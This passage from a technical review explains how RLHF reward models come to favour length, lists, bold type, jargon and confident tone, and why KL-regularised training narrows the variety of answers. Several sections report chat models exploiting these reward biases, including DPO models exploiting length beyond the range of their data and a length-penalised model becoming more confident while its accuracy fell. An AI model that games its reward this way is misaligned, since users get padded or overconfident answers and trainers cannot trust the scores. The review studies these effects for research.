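The reward is highest when an answer has L tokens, and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the SFT model. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of its comparisons and the ordinary RLHF model won 58%. The length-only model won 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the ordinary RLHF model won 58% and 63%.

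Training the WebGPT model only for length must have changed its answers in some way the judges liked besides making them longer. Its answers averaged just 118 tokens, compared with 100 for the SFT model. When the researchers instead took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible for the improvement. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, as repetitive padding would require, so the model may have had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%. The experiment shows that the learned reward was barely more useful than a target length, at least according to these judges. It doesn't show that the answers failed to improve.

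#### Why the reward models relied on length

If the labels' bias toward longer answers were the only cause of the reward model's length bias, removing it from the labels should fix the reward model. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for each difference in length (20 tokens, for example), the longer answer won as often as it lost. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

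| | Correlation with length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but left a reward model that was barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little else. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured length even though length no longer predicted the winner. Balancing worked best on Stack. A chat model trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with the SFT model's 203, and the judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. So RLHF doesn't have to make answers longer if the labels contain something else the reward model can learn.

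To see what the reward models were learning, the researchers trained them for five passes through the data and tracked the gap between their scores for the answer labellers preferred and the one they rejected. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, which means the models never learned to tell the two answers apart. The pairs they ranked correctly and with confidence were mostly ones in which labellers had preferred the longer answer. When the models were confidently wrong, labellers had nearly always preferred the shorter one.

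The reward models therefore seem to have learned to favour length from a small number of easy pairs, and to have learned very little from most of the others. A WebGPT reward model trained without the easy pairs still had a correlation of 0.67 with length, and its accuracy fell to 58.8%. A larger reward model was only slightly more accurate.

Changes to the PPO stage were less effective than balancing had been on Stack. Singhal and colleagues tried a heavier KL penalty, rescaled rewards and a rule that skipped very long answers. Answers were then mostly shorter than with ordinary RLHF, but still longer than the SFT model's. On WebGPT and Stack, a direct penalty for length stopped the reward from rising at all, as one would expect if writing more was the main way to raise it.

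Reward models don't always learn to favor longer answers. The researchers also trained one on labels for harmlessness, and it tended to give longer answers lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.3. PPO with this reward model didn't lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so here the easy feature to learn was brevity.

### Lists and bold type

The same thing happens with formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers that contained a feature such as bold type and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each of six features and gave them to several reward models. The table shows the results for one of the models, FsfairX, beside the frequency of each feature in the 700,000 preference pairs used to train it.

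| Feature | In winning answers | In losing answers | Reward model chose version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favored the same direction as the labels on all six features, even when the winning and losing answers differed by about half a percentage point or less. But the last column may overstate the strength of its preferences, because when two answers are identical except for bold type, a tiny bonus for bold is enough to decide nearly every pair. The table doesn't show how large the bonus is, or whether it would outweigh a factual error.

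To test cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing a list from another dataset, then added a few pairs in which a version with a list beat the same text without one. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with the list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

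So a reward model can pick up a formatting preference from very few examples. But the list won in every added pair, and nothing else differed between the two answers. A real dataset contains many pairs in which the list loses, or wins for some other reason.

The researchers then used these reward models to train chat models, which began to use more lists and bold type. The increase was larger with PPO, and with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new answers from the model during training, than with DPO on a fixed set of answers. After 20,000 pairs, the repeated version was already about as biased as ordinary DPO after 60,000. When training keeps scoring a model's newest answers, it can reinforce a small increase in formatting, then a larger one.

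### Asking people and reward models about the same pairs

None of these experiments shows what people would have chosen. Answers with lists may also be better answers, in which case a reward model that scores them higher is partly right. Comparing a reward model with its training labels doesn't show whether it exaggerates people's preferences, because the two answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways.

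The cleanest test is to write pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, such as length, and have both people and reward models choose between them. If both choose the longer version equally often, the reward model reflects people's preference for length, but if the reward model chooses it much more often, that preference can't explain the difference.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on four reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as length or jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both versions had any quirks introduced by GPT-4o's rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

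People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. For lists, people and reward models both favored the more structured version about 90% of the time. The reward models therefore don't exaggerate the preference for lists, at least when comparing the same text with and without one.

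The reward models also scored vague answers higher in about 61% of pairs, and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. One question asked how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed particular language models and how to train them. The vague one had sections on "Data Utilization" and "Prospective Trajectories" but said little in them. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher, which resembles the habit Schulman described of covering every possibility. For vagueness, however, the three human judges were the paper's own authors.

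#### Did the reward models exaggerate the labels?

Reward models can differ from people without having exaggerated their training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs that all four reward models had trained on. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. The reward models chose jargon slightly less often than that in the rewritten pairs.

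For jargon, the problem seems to be confounding rather than exaggeration. Technical terms probably appeared in answers that were better for other reasons, such as detail or accuracy. The reward models learned to associate the terms with quality and kept rewarding them in answers that were otherwise no better.

The preference for length looks more like true exaggeration. In the new judgements, people mostly chose the shorter version, and length had about the same relationship to winning in the training labels. The reward models still scored the longer version higher, so neither set of human choices explains the preference, and its source is unclear.

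The results for length are limited because the added words were often padding. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became one that begins "While engaging in consistent physical activity, particularly aerobic exercises". People may dislike padding and still prefer a long answer that tells them more, as labellers often seem to. The three judges also agreed poorly about length. They scored 71.9% on the paper's measure of agreement, while people choosing at random between two answers would score 75%. The overall preference for shorter answers was too large to be chance, but it was weak.

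The closest feature to formality in these tests is jargon. None of the studies compared how reward models and people judge formal and casual versions of the same answer.

#### Correcting the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues next trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 extra pairs for each feature, most of them made by adding the feature to an already rejected answer. This cut the preference for length by 15 percentage points and the preference for jargon by 26. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so these preferences weren't necessary for judging answers well.

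But the corrected models didn't clearly agree with people more often about length. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of 11. A reward model can score the longer answer higher about as often as people prefer it, but still do so in pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

### Newer reward models

Developers have known about the length problem for years, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordy solutions averaged 477 words and the others fewer than 200. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution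 to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is short or wordy.

The oldest reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, usually chose the correct solution when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have replaced it with a preference for brevity.

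Newer reward models penalize length only in some cases. On RewardBench 2, one leading model's scores still had a correlation of 0.27 with length, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Among answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters most in training, the five models' correlations had an average size of only 0.10, whereas Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and answers, but length clearly has much less influence on these newer models' scores. If a chat model trained with one of them writes too much, the reward model is no longer the obvious cause. However, large companies' reward models are private and may behave differently.

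#### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining bias without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long vector, h, before converting it to a score. The researchers averaged the vectors for wordy solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly corresponds to wordiness. They then removed that component from every answer:

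h_new = h − (p · h)p

If wordiness is stored mainly along this one direction, the new score should no longer depend on it. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction reduced both DeBERTa's preference for wordy solutions and the newer models' preference for short ones.

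#### Hedging and familiar styles

All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Even when both answers were wrong, the models scored the one that sounded certain higher. They would probably give InstructGPT's "There is no clear answer" a low score, so if a newer chatbot hedges, reward models like these are unlikely to be the reason.

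The reward models also responded to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of ten chat models was to write a given answer, compared with the other nine. If a reward model's scores didn't depend on any chat model's style, they shouldn't be related to this relative likelihood. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. In those cases, a single model's style was associated with 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranked answers.

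If different companies trained with reward models that favoured the same style, their chatbots would drift towards it and become more alike. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and most of the correlations are weak. Some of the reward models also penalised particular styles. The most direct evidence on uniformity is the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which choosing the highest-scoring of 16 summaries did not make summaries of different posts more alike.

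### What happens when one bias is suppressed

The obvious way to shorten answers is to subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with *One Bias After Another*, shows how this can backfire. The researchers trained a small Llama 3.2 chat model with a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.

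However, the model's stated confidence in its answers also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without multiple-choice options, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

They argue that training pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges also add words, so dropping them raises the score in two ways. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The hedges may have disappeared only because dropping them saved tokens, and accuracy may have suffered because shorter answers left less room to work something out. A comparison using a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes hedging would help.

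The formatting tests show a similar pattern. OffsetBias is a reward model made by training FsfairX further on data meant to remove several other biases. It chose bold type less often than FsfairX did (77.5% versus 95.5%) but chose lists more often (84% versus 68.5%).

#### Corrections that only seem to work

*Reward Bias Substitution* also re-tests a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length across a whole set of answers, then subtracts that trend. Across all prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one.

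The two results can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to good essays and low scores to poor one-line replies, but length doesn't affect its scores for essays on the same topic. Across all prompts, score and length will rise together. A correction that removes this trend will penalise the longer of two equally good essays. RLHF mostly learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so training on the corrected scores would push the chat model towards shorter essays without making them better.

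The paper proves more generally that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the answers worse, because the result depends on what the chat model writes after training. The researchers surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases, and none reported enough about the trained model's other habits to tell these outcomes apart. None measured whether the trained model became more confident, which is what happened when the researchers penalised length.

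## Would the training objective narrow the answers even with a perfect reward?

Even with a perfect reward, the training objective would narrow the answers at the settings developers usually choose. If people like one answer slightly better than another, the model that best meets the objective gives the better-liked answer nearly every time. If they like both equally, the exact solution keeps the reference model's odds of giving one rather than the other, so any further narrowing must come from how training works in practice. Researchers have proposed several objectives that keep more variety, with mixed results.

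### The odds between two answers

Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes, so that its scores match the labellers' choices exactly. For two answers to the same prompt, the rescaling constant in the exact solution for RLHF cancels, which leaves

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The trained model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds times a factor that depends on the reward gap and β.

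Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), so the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model also gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A about 98% of the time.

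*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule for RLHF and DPO, and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would give A if the reference model were equally likely to give either answer.

| Labellers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
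| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues argue that a model trained this way would pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people only slightly preferred it. That is true at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the model would pick a word preferred 51% of the time only 60% of the time. If people prefer both words equally, training favors neither at any β.

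Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the labellers disagreed. If the 40% misread the question, a model that ignores their choices is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagree on 37% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement may be random error.

Even when users really do disagree, a model that reproduces their disagreement isn't obviously better. If six in ten users want A and the rest want B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The objective suits a user who wants one answer, but it serves people badly if they want ten different ideas or if many of them get their ideas from the same model.

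### Doesn't the KL penalty preserve variety?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the best possible model gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Better labels wouldn't help, because this is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible answer. If several answers tie for the top score, any split among them is optimal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that this includes putting all the probability on one of them.

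Korbak and colleagues showed that the exact solution amounts to Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argued that the penalty therefore lets RLHF keep the original model's fluency and diversity. The penalty does guarantee that any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero.

But an answer with a nonzero probability can still be too rare to add useful variety. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, a user would have to ask about 59 times, on average, to see the minority answer once. A user who asked ten times would have about a 16% chance of seeing it, compared with 99% if the model split its answers 60 to 40. With an 80/20 split among labellers, the minority answer would appear about once in a million requests.

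A heavier penalty for departing from the reference model would preserve more variety in theory, but it would also hold the model closer to one that is worse at giving people what they want. It may not work in practice. When Kirk and colleagues tried a heavier penalty, variety fell further, which the objective's exact solution doesn't explain.

### Equal rewards and the direction of the penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against the objective in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They conclude that at common settings, even a model trained perfectly, with unlimited computing power and no errors, would often concentrate on a single kind of good answer. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they call common, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

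They also examine what happens when correct answers all have the same reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The factor exp(0/β) is 1, so the odds between two correct answers stay exactly as they were in the reference model. In one of their simulations, an answer that started out 15 times as likely as an equally good rival ended up 15 times as likely. Changing β makes no difference. (A typicality bias in the reward would break the tie.)

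When answers differ in both reward and how likely the reference model is to give them, β determines which difference matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a common simulated answer a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the two should be equally likely when β is about 0.13, and the trained model switched from the common answer to the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Outside a narrow range of β, one answer dominates. It is the common answer when the penalty is heavier and the higher-reward answer when it is lighter.

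#### Reversing the penalty

One popular explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL penalty. RLHF normally uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over answers that the chat model writes. The forward KL divergence averages over answers that the reference model writes, so it penalises the chat model heavily for dropping any of them. In textbooks, reverse KL is called "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", and some researchers have switched to forward KL hoping to keep more variety.

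GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting a simple shape to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it must either settle on one peak or spread across both, and the direction of the divergence determines which. A flexible model can match both peaks under either version. What matters then is whether the target has two peaks, and with the forward penalty the target is

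π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, this formula gives the majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the usual penalty. With β = 0.01 the figure rises to 99%. Reversing the penalty helps a little, but a small β still leads to near-uniform answers.

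The published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm developers use. That conclusion is well supported when rewards differ and β is small, but it is too strong when rewards are equal, because the objective then keeps the reference model's existing narrowness without adding to it. For example, if SFT has made one good answer 15 times as likely as another, the objective fails to correct the imbalance but did not cause it.

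### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch of sampled answers, it picks out those whose reward is above some threshold, and takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards, and the rest get a bonus that is larger for rarer answers. Putting this reward into the exact solution cancels π_ref(y), the answer's probability under the reference model, so every good answer ends up with the same probability.

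The researchers first trained a small Qwen model to choose at random between 1 and 2, giving both numbers the same reward if the format was right. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one of the training runs. With MARA, many runs produced a nearly even mix. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model on real users' requests and tested it on creative prompts, with a second reward model as judge.

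| Model | Reward from second judge | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. MARA raised the number of distinct answers, but each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain looks substantial, and even that could be partly chance. Variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell under every method, and MARA did not restore it. In this experiment, ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little loss to reverse.

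One possible reason for the weak result is that MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, not of ideas. If a batch contains eight good metaphors about rivers and two about thieves, giving all ten the same probability still produces a river metaphor 80% of the time. MARA also gives no bonus to ideas that the model never samples.

### Changing the penalty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), by Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su, Qi Long and others, traces the problem to the reference model. Even at β = 1, the trained model matches the labellers' preferences between two answers only if the reference model was equally likely to give either one. Suppose the reference model is 99 times as likely to give A as B, while 60% of labellers prefer B. The trained model is then 99 × (0.4/0.6) = 66 times as likely to give A, so it gives the less popular answer more than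 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call such cases preference collapse.

They sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B to see how often the reference model is this lopsided. The reference model usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities. If so, the comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model can strongly favour one particular 50-word text over one particular 100-word text without favouring the opinion in the shorter one.

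Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), whose average is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. They prove that with this bonus, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), regardless of the reference model. If labellers split 60/40 between two answers, the model produces those answers in the same ratio.

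Unfortunately, the reference model also kept the text readable. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model trained on ordinary answers may not give gibberish low scores. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT this way, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. So they restricted the bonus to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

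This version matched the reward model's preferences 29% to 41% better than ordinary RLHF, but it did not make the answers more varied. With β = 1, the best-matching version of Llama had an entropy of 0.79, compared with 1.05 for ordinary RLHF, and its answers averaged 254 tokens instead of 108. The bonus may have caused the extra length, since each additional token lowers a text's probability and so raises −log π(y).

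#### Weighting variety separately

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty in two. One part, the cross-entropy, penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The other is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The usual objective gives both parts the weight β, so lowering β to let the model learn more from its rewards also weakens the bonus for variety. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy bonus its own weight, w, and the exact solution becomes

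π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/w) × exp(r(y)/w)

With w = β this is ordinary RLHF. With w = 1, and an indifferent reference model, 60/40 labels give 60/40 answers.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and with a DPO-style version of their own method, soft preference learning. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, both of the DPO stories they print were about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Raising the temperature added variety but soon produced nonsense words, because it makes every token more random regardless of whether the whole sentence still makes sense. Soft preference learning produced one story about a Dr. Alanna whose mother has cancer and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes whose sister is unconscious. Across nine combinations of quality and diversity measures, soft preference learning always gave a better trade-off than DPO with a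 raised temperature.

The extra variety still reduced quality well before w reached 1, and the best results came from an intermediate setting. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The new method did better only on hard problems with many attempts, where trying different approaches helps. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, it beat DPO by 10%.

The method's success also doesn't show that the objective caused the collapse, because the method would undo narrowing from SFT as readily as narrowing from preference training. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1. If the reference model is twice as likely to write "river" as "thief", it contributes odds of only 2^0.1, or 1.07 to 1.

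### Choosing different preference pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes the pairs used for training. It samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then pairs the rarest answer in a high-scoring group with the most common answer in a low-scoring group, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. Training on these pairs raises the probability of answers that are both good and unusual.

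Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO by asking Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before this training, the model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The reward was 1 for any correctly formatted description and 0 for anything else, so the choice of name did not affect it. DivPO produced up to 30% more variety than the original model and up to 45.6% more than a version of DPO that kept collecting new answers during training. In story writing, the researchers report a 74.6% increase in diversity with similar quality.

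The persona test also tests the theory, because its reward was perfect. A program checked the format, and every valid persona got the same score. The exact solution would have kept the names in their original proportions. Ordinary DPO made the personas less varied, especially when the model trained on its own newest answers, so something other than the exact solution must have caused the loss of variety.

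### Collapse during training

In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with 1 and 2, most of the runs that collapsed settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, but a few apparently settled on 2. This is also puzzling, because the exact solution never makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns only from the answers it samples, and it samples common answers more often, so it has more chances to reinforce them. In a simplified setting with no penalty, where the model just picks from a list of answers, they show that the odds change at the rate

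d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

Here p_A is the current probability of A, and a_A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If A and B have the same reward, their advantages are equal, but the more common answer still becomes more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a model starts out giving the correct answer A 40% of the time, an equally correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 40% of the time. A is then twice as likely as B. Solving the equation shows that A becomes about 8 times as likely as B by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and about 23 times as likely when they reach 0.1%. With a KL penalty, the exact solution would have kept A twice as likely as B.

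Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this collapse inevitable and say it grows exponentially. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero, so the drift in this example keeps slowing. A KL penalty would also pull the odds back towards those of the reference model, though only weakly if β is small. Real models don't always behave this way either, since reinforcement learning without a penalty made the answers of Olmo 3's reasoning model slightly more varied on most tasks.

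#### Many routes to the same answer

In another of their experiments, which is closer to writing, a program moves across a grid towards one of two goals with equal rewards, but 35 paths lead to the first goal and only 7 to the second. Under ordinary training, the program reached both goals early on, then drifted until it went to the first nearly every time. The same may happen with ideas expressed in words. If a model can write about time as a river in many ways but as a thief in only a few, the river metaphor will get more reinforcement even if readers like both equally.

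The proposed correction divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the current group of samples. If 12 of 16 answers reach the first goal and the other four reach the second, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each of the 12 and 4 for each of the other four, so the rewards for each goal total 16. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, language models trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for ordinary GRPO.

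These results show that the correction improves coverage, but not how much variety ordinary training had removed. The correction would also be hard to use for chat. Two puzzle solutions are either the same or different, but almost no two stories are identical, so a judge would first have to decide which stories share an idea.

### When the model can't reach the target

The exact solution also assumes that the chat model can represent any set of probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies what happens when it can't. With right-or-wrong rewards, shrinking β towards zero moves the ideal solution towards the base model with its wrong answers removed, which keeps all the variety among the correct ones. A real model may be unable to produce all those correct answers without also making mistakes. When β is small, training penalises mistakes far more than departures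 from the base model, so it favours a few answers the model can produce reliably.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model can see only the previous digit when it chooses the next one, so it chooses the last digit without seeing the first. It can still score well by repeating the same digit. With β = 0.2, it gave 000, 111 or 222 about 97% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gave 000 alone 97% of the time. The ideal solution would have given the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 about half the probability.

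A large language model can easily remember the first of three digits, so the example isn't direct evidence about chatbots, and Dymetman presents the argument as a prediction rather than a guarantee. But large models make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. If a model can reliably write a coherent story about a lighthouse keeper but its heist stories are sometimes incoherent, even an accurate reward for coherence would push it towards writing about lighthouse keepers.

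### Which answer wins

None of these mechanisms inherently favours long or formal text. In the odds formula, length and style affect the result only through the reward and the reference model. If 60% of labellers preferred short, casual answers, the same objective with β = 0.1 would make the model give short, casual answers 98% of the time. The objective can therefore turn a slight preference for length or formality into a much stronger one, but the preference has to come from the labels, the reward model or the example answers.

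The objective alone also can't explain why different companies' models resemble one another. When a small early advantage or chance decides which of several equally good answers wins, separate training runs can settle on different answers, as they apparently did with 1 and 2. Each model would then be repetitive, but would overuse a different name. For several companies' models to settle on Elias, they must have had something in common beforehand.

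## Do the loss formulas favour longer answers?

When preferred answers are slightly longer than rejected ones, training with the DPO loss can make a model's answers much longer. The effect reverses when the preferred answers are shorter, so the loss doesn't inherently favour length. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, has a different flaw: it penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Researchers have proposed corrections to both formulas, but these don't always make answers shorter.

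### The DPO loss, token by token

For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where r(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula, written in terms of the gap between the two rewards. Researchers call r the implicit reward. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

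r(y) = β × Σ log(π(token)/π_ref(token))

Each probability here depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A longer answer has more terms in its sum.

Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, and training raises the log-ratio of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer's total log-ratio rises by 2.0, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before, while the rejected answer's rises by 0.5, which makes it about 1.6 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the gap in reward grows by 0.15, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the preferred answer rises from 50% to about 54%. The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about why one answer is better.

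If the preferred answer is the shorter one, with 50 tokens, raising every token's log-probability by the same amount narrows the gap and increases the loss. Training can then reduce the loss by lowering every token's log-probability, which lowers the longer answer's total more. At the start of training, the pressure for a uniform shift is proportional to the average length of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones, so it is zero if the averages are equal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the DPO update encourages long answers if the preferred answers are systematically longer.

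Summing the tokens' log-probabilities follows from the exact solution for RLHF, which uses the probability of the whole answer. With enough data, the model should also learn which long answers are bad. The sum still matters because shifting every token's log-probability by the same amount is an easy way to reduce the loss before the model learns anything subtler.

### Twice as long

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) published the first study of length growth under DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the other, a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

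The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, much longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. A weaker KL penalty gave longer answers. On HH-RLHF, the length nearly doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was highest at that point. Further training made the answers longer but did not raise the win rate.

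Park and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward rises with length. It barely did for answers in the training data, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for answers the DPO models wrote themselves. They conclude that DPO models exploit length outside the range of their data, much as RLHF models exploit a reward model. Part of this result follows from the formula, though. A trained model tends to write tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, so the log-ratio of its own text is positive on average, and each extra token tends to add to the total. The implicit reward would therefore rise with length even if the model had no tendency to write longer answers.

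### Three corrections

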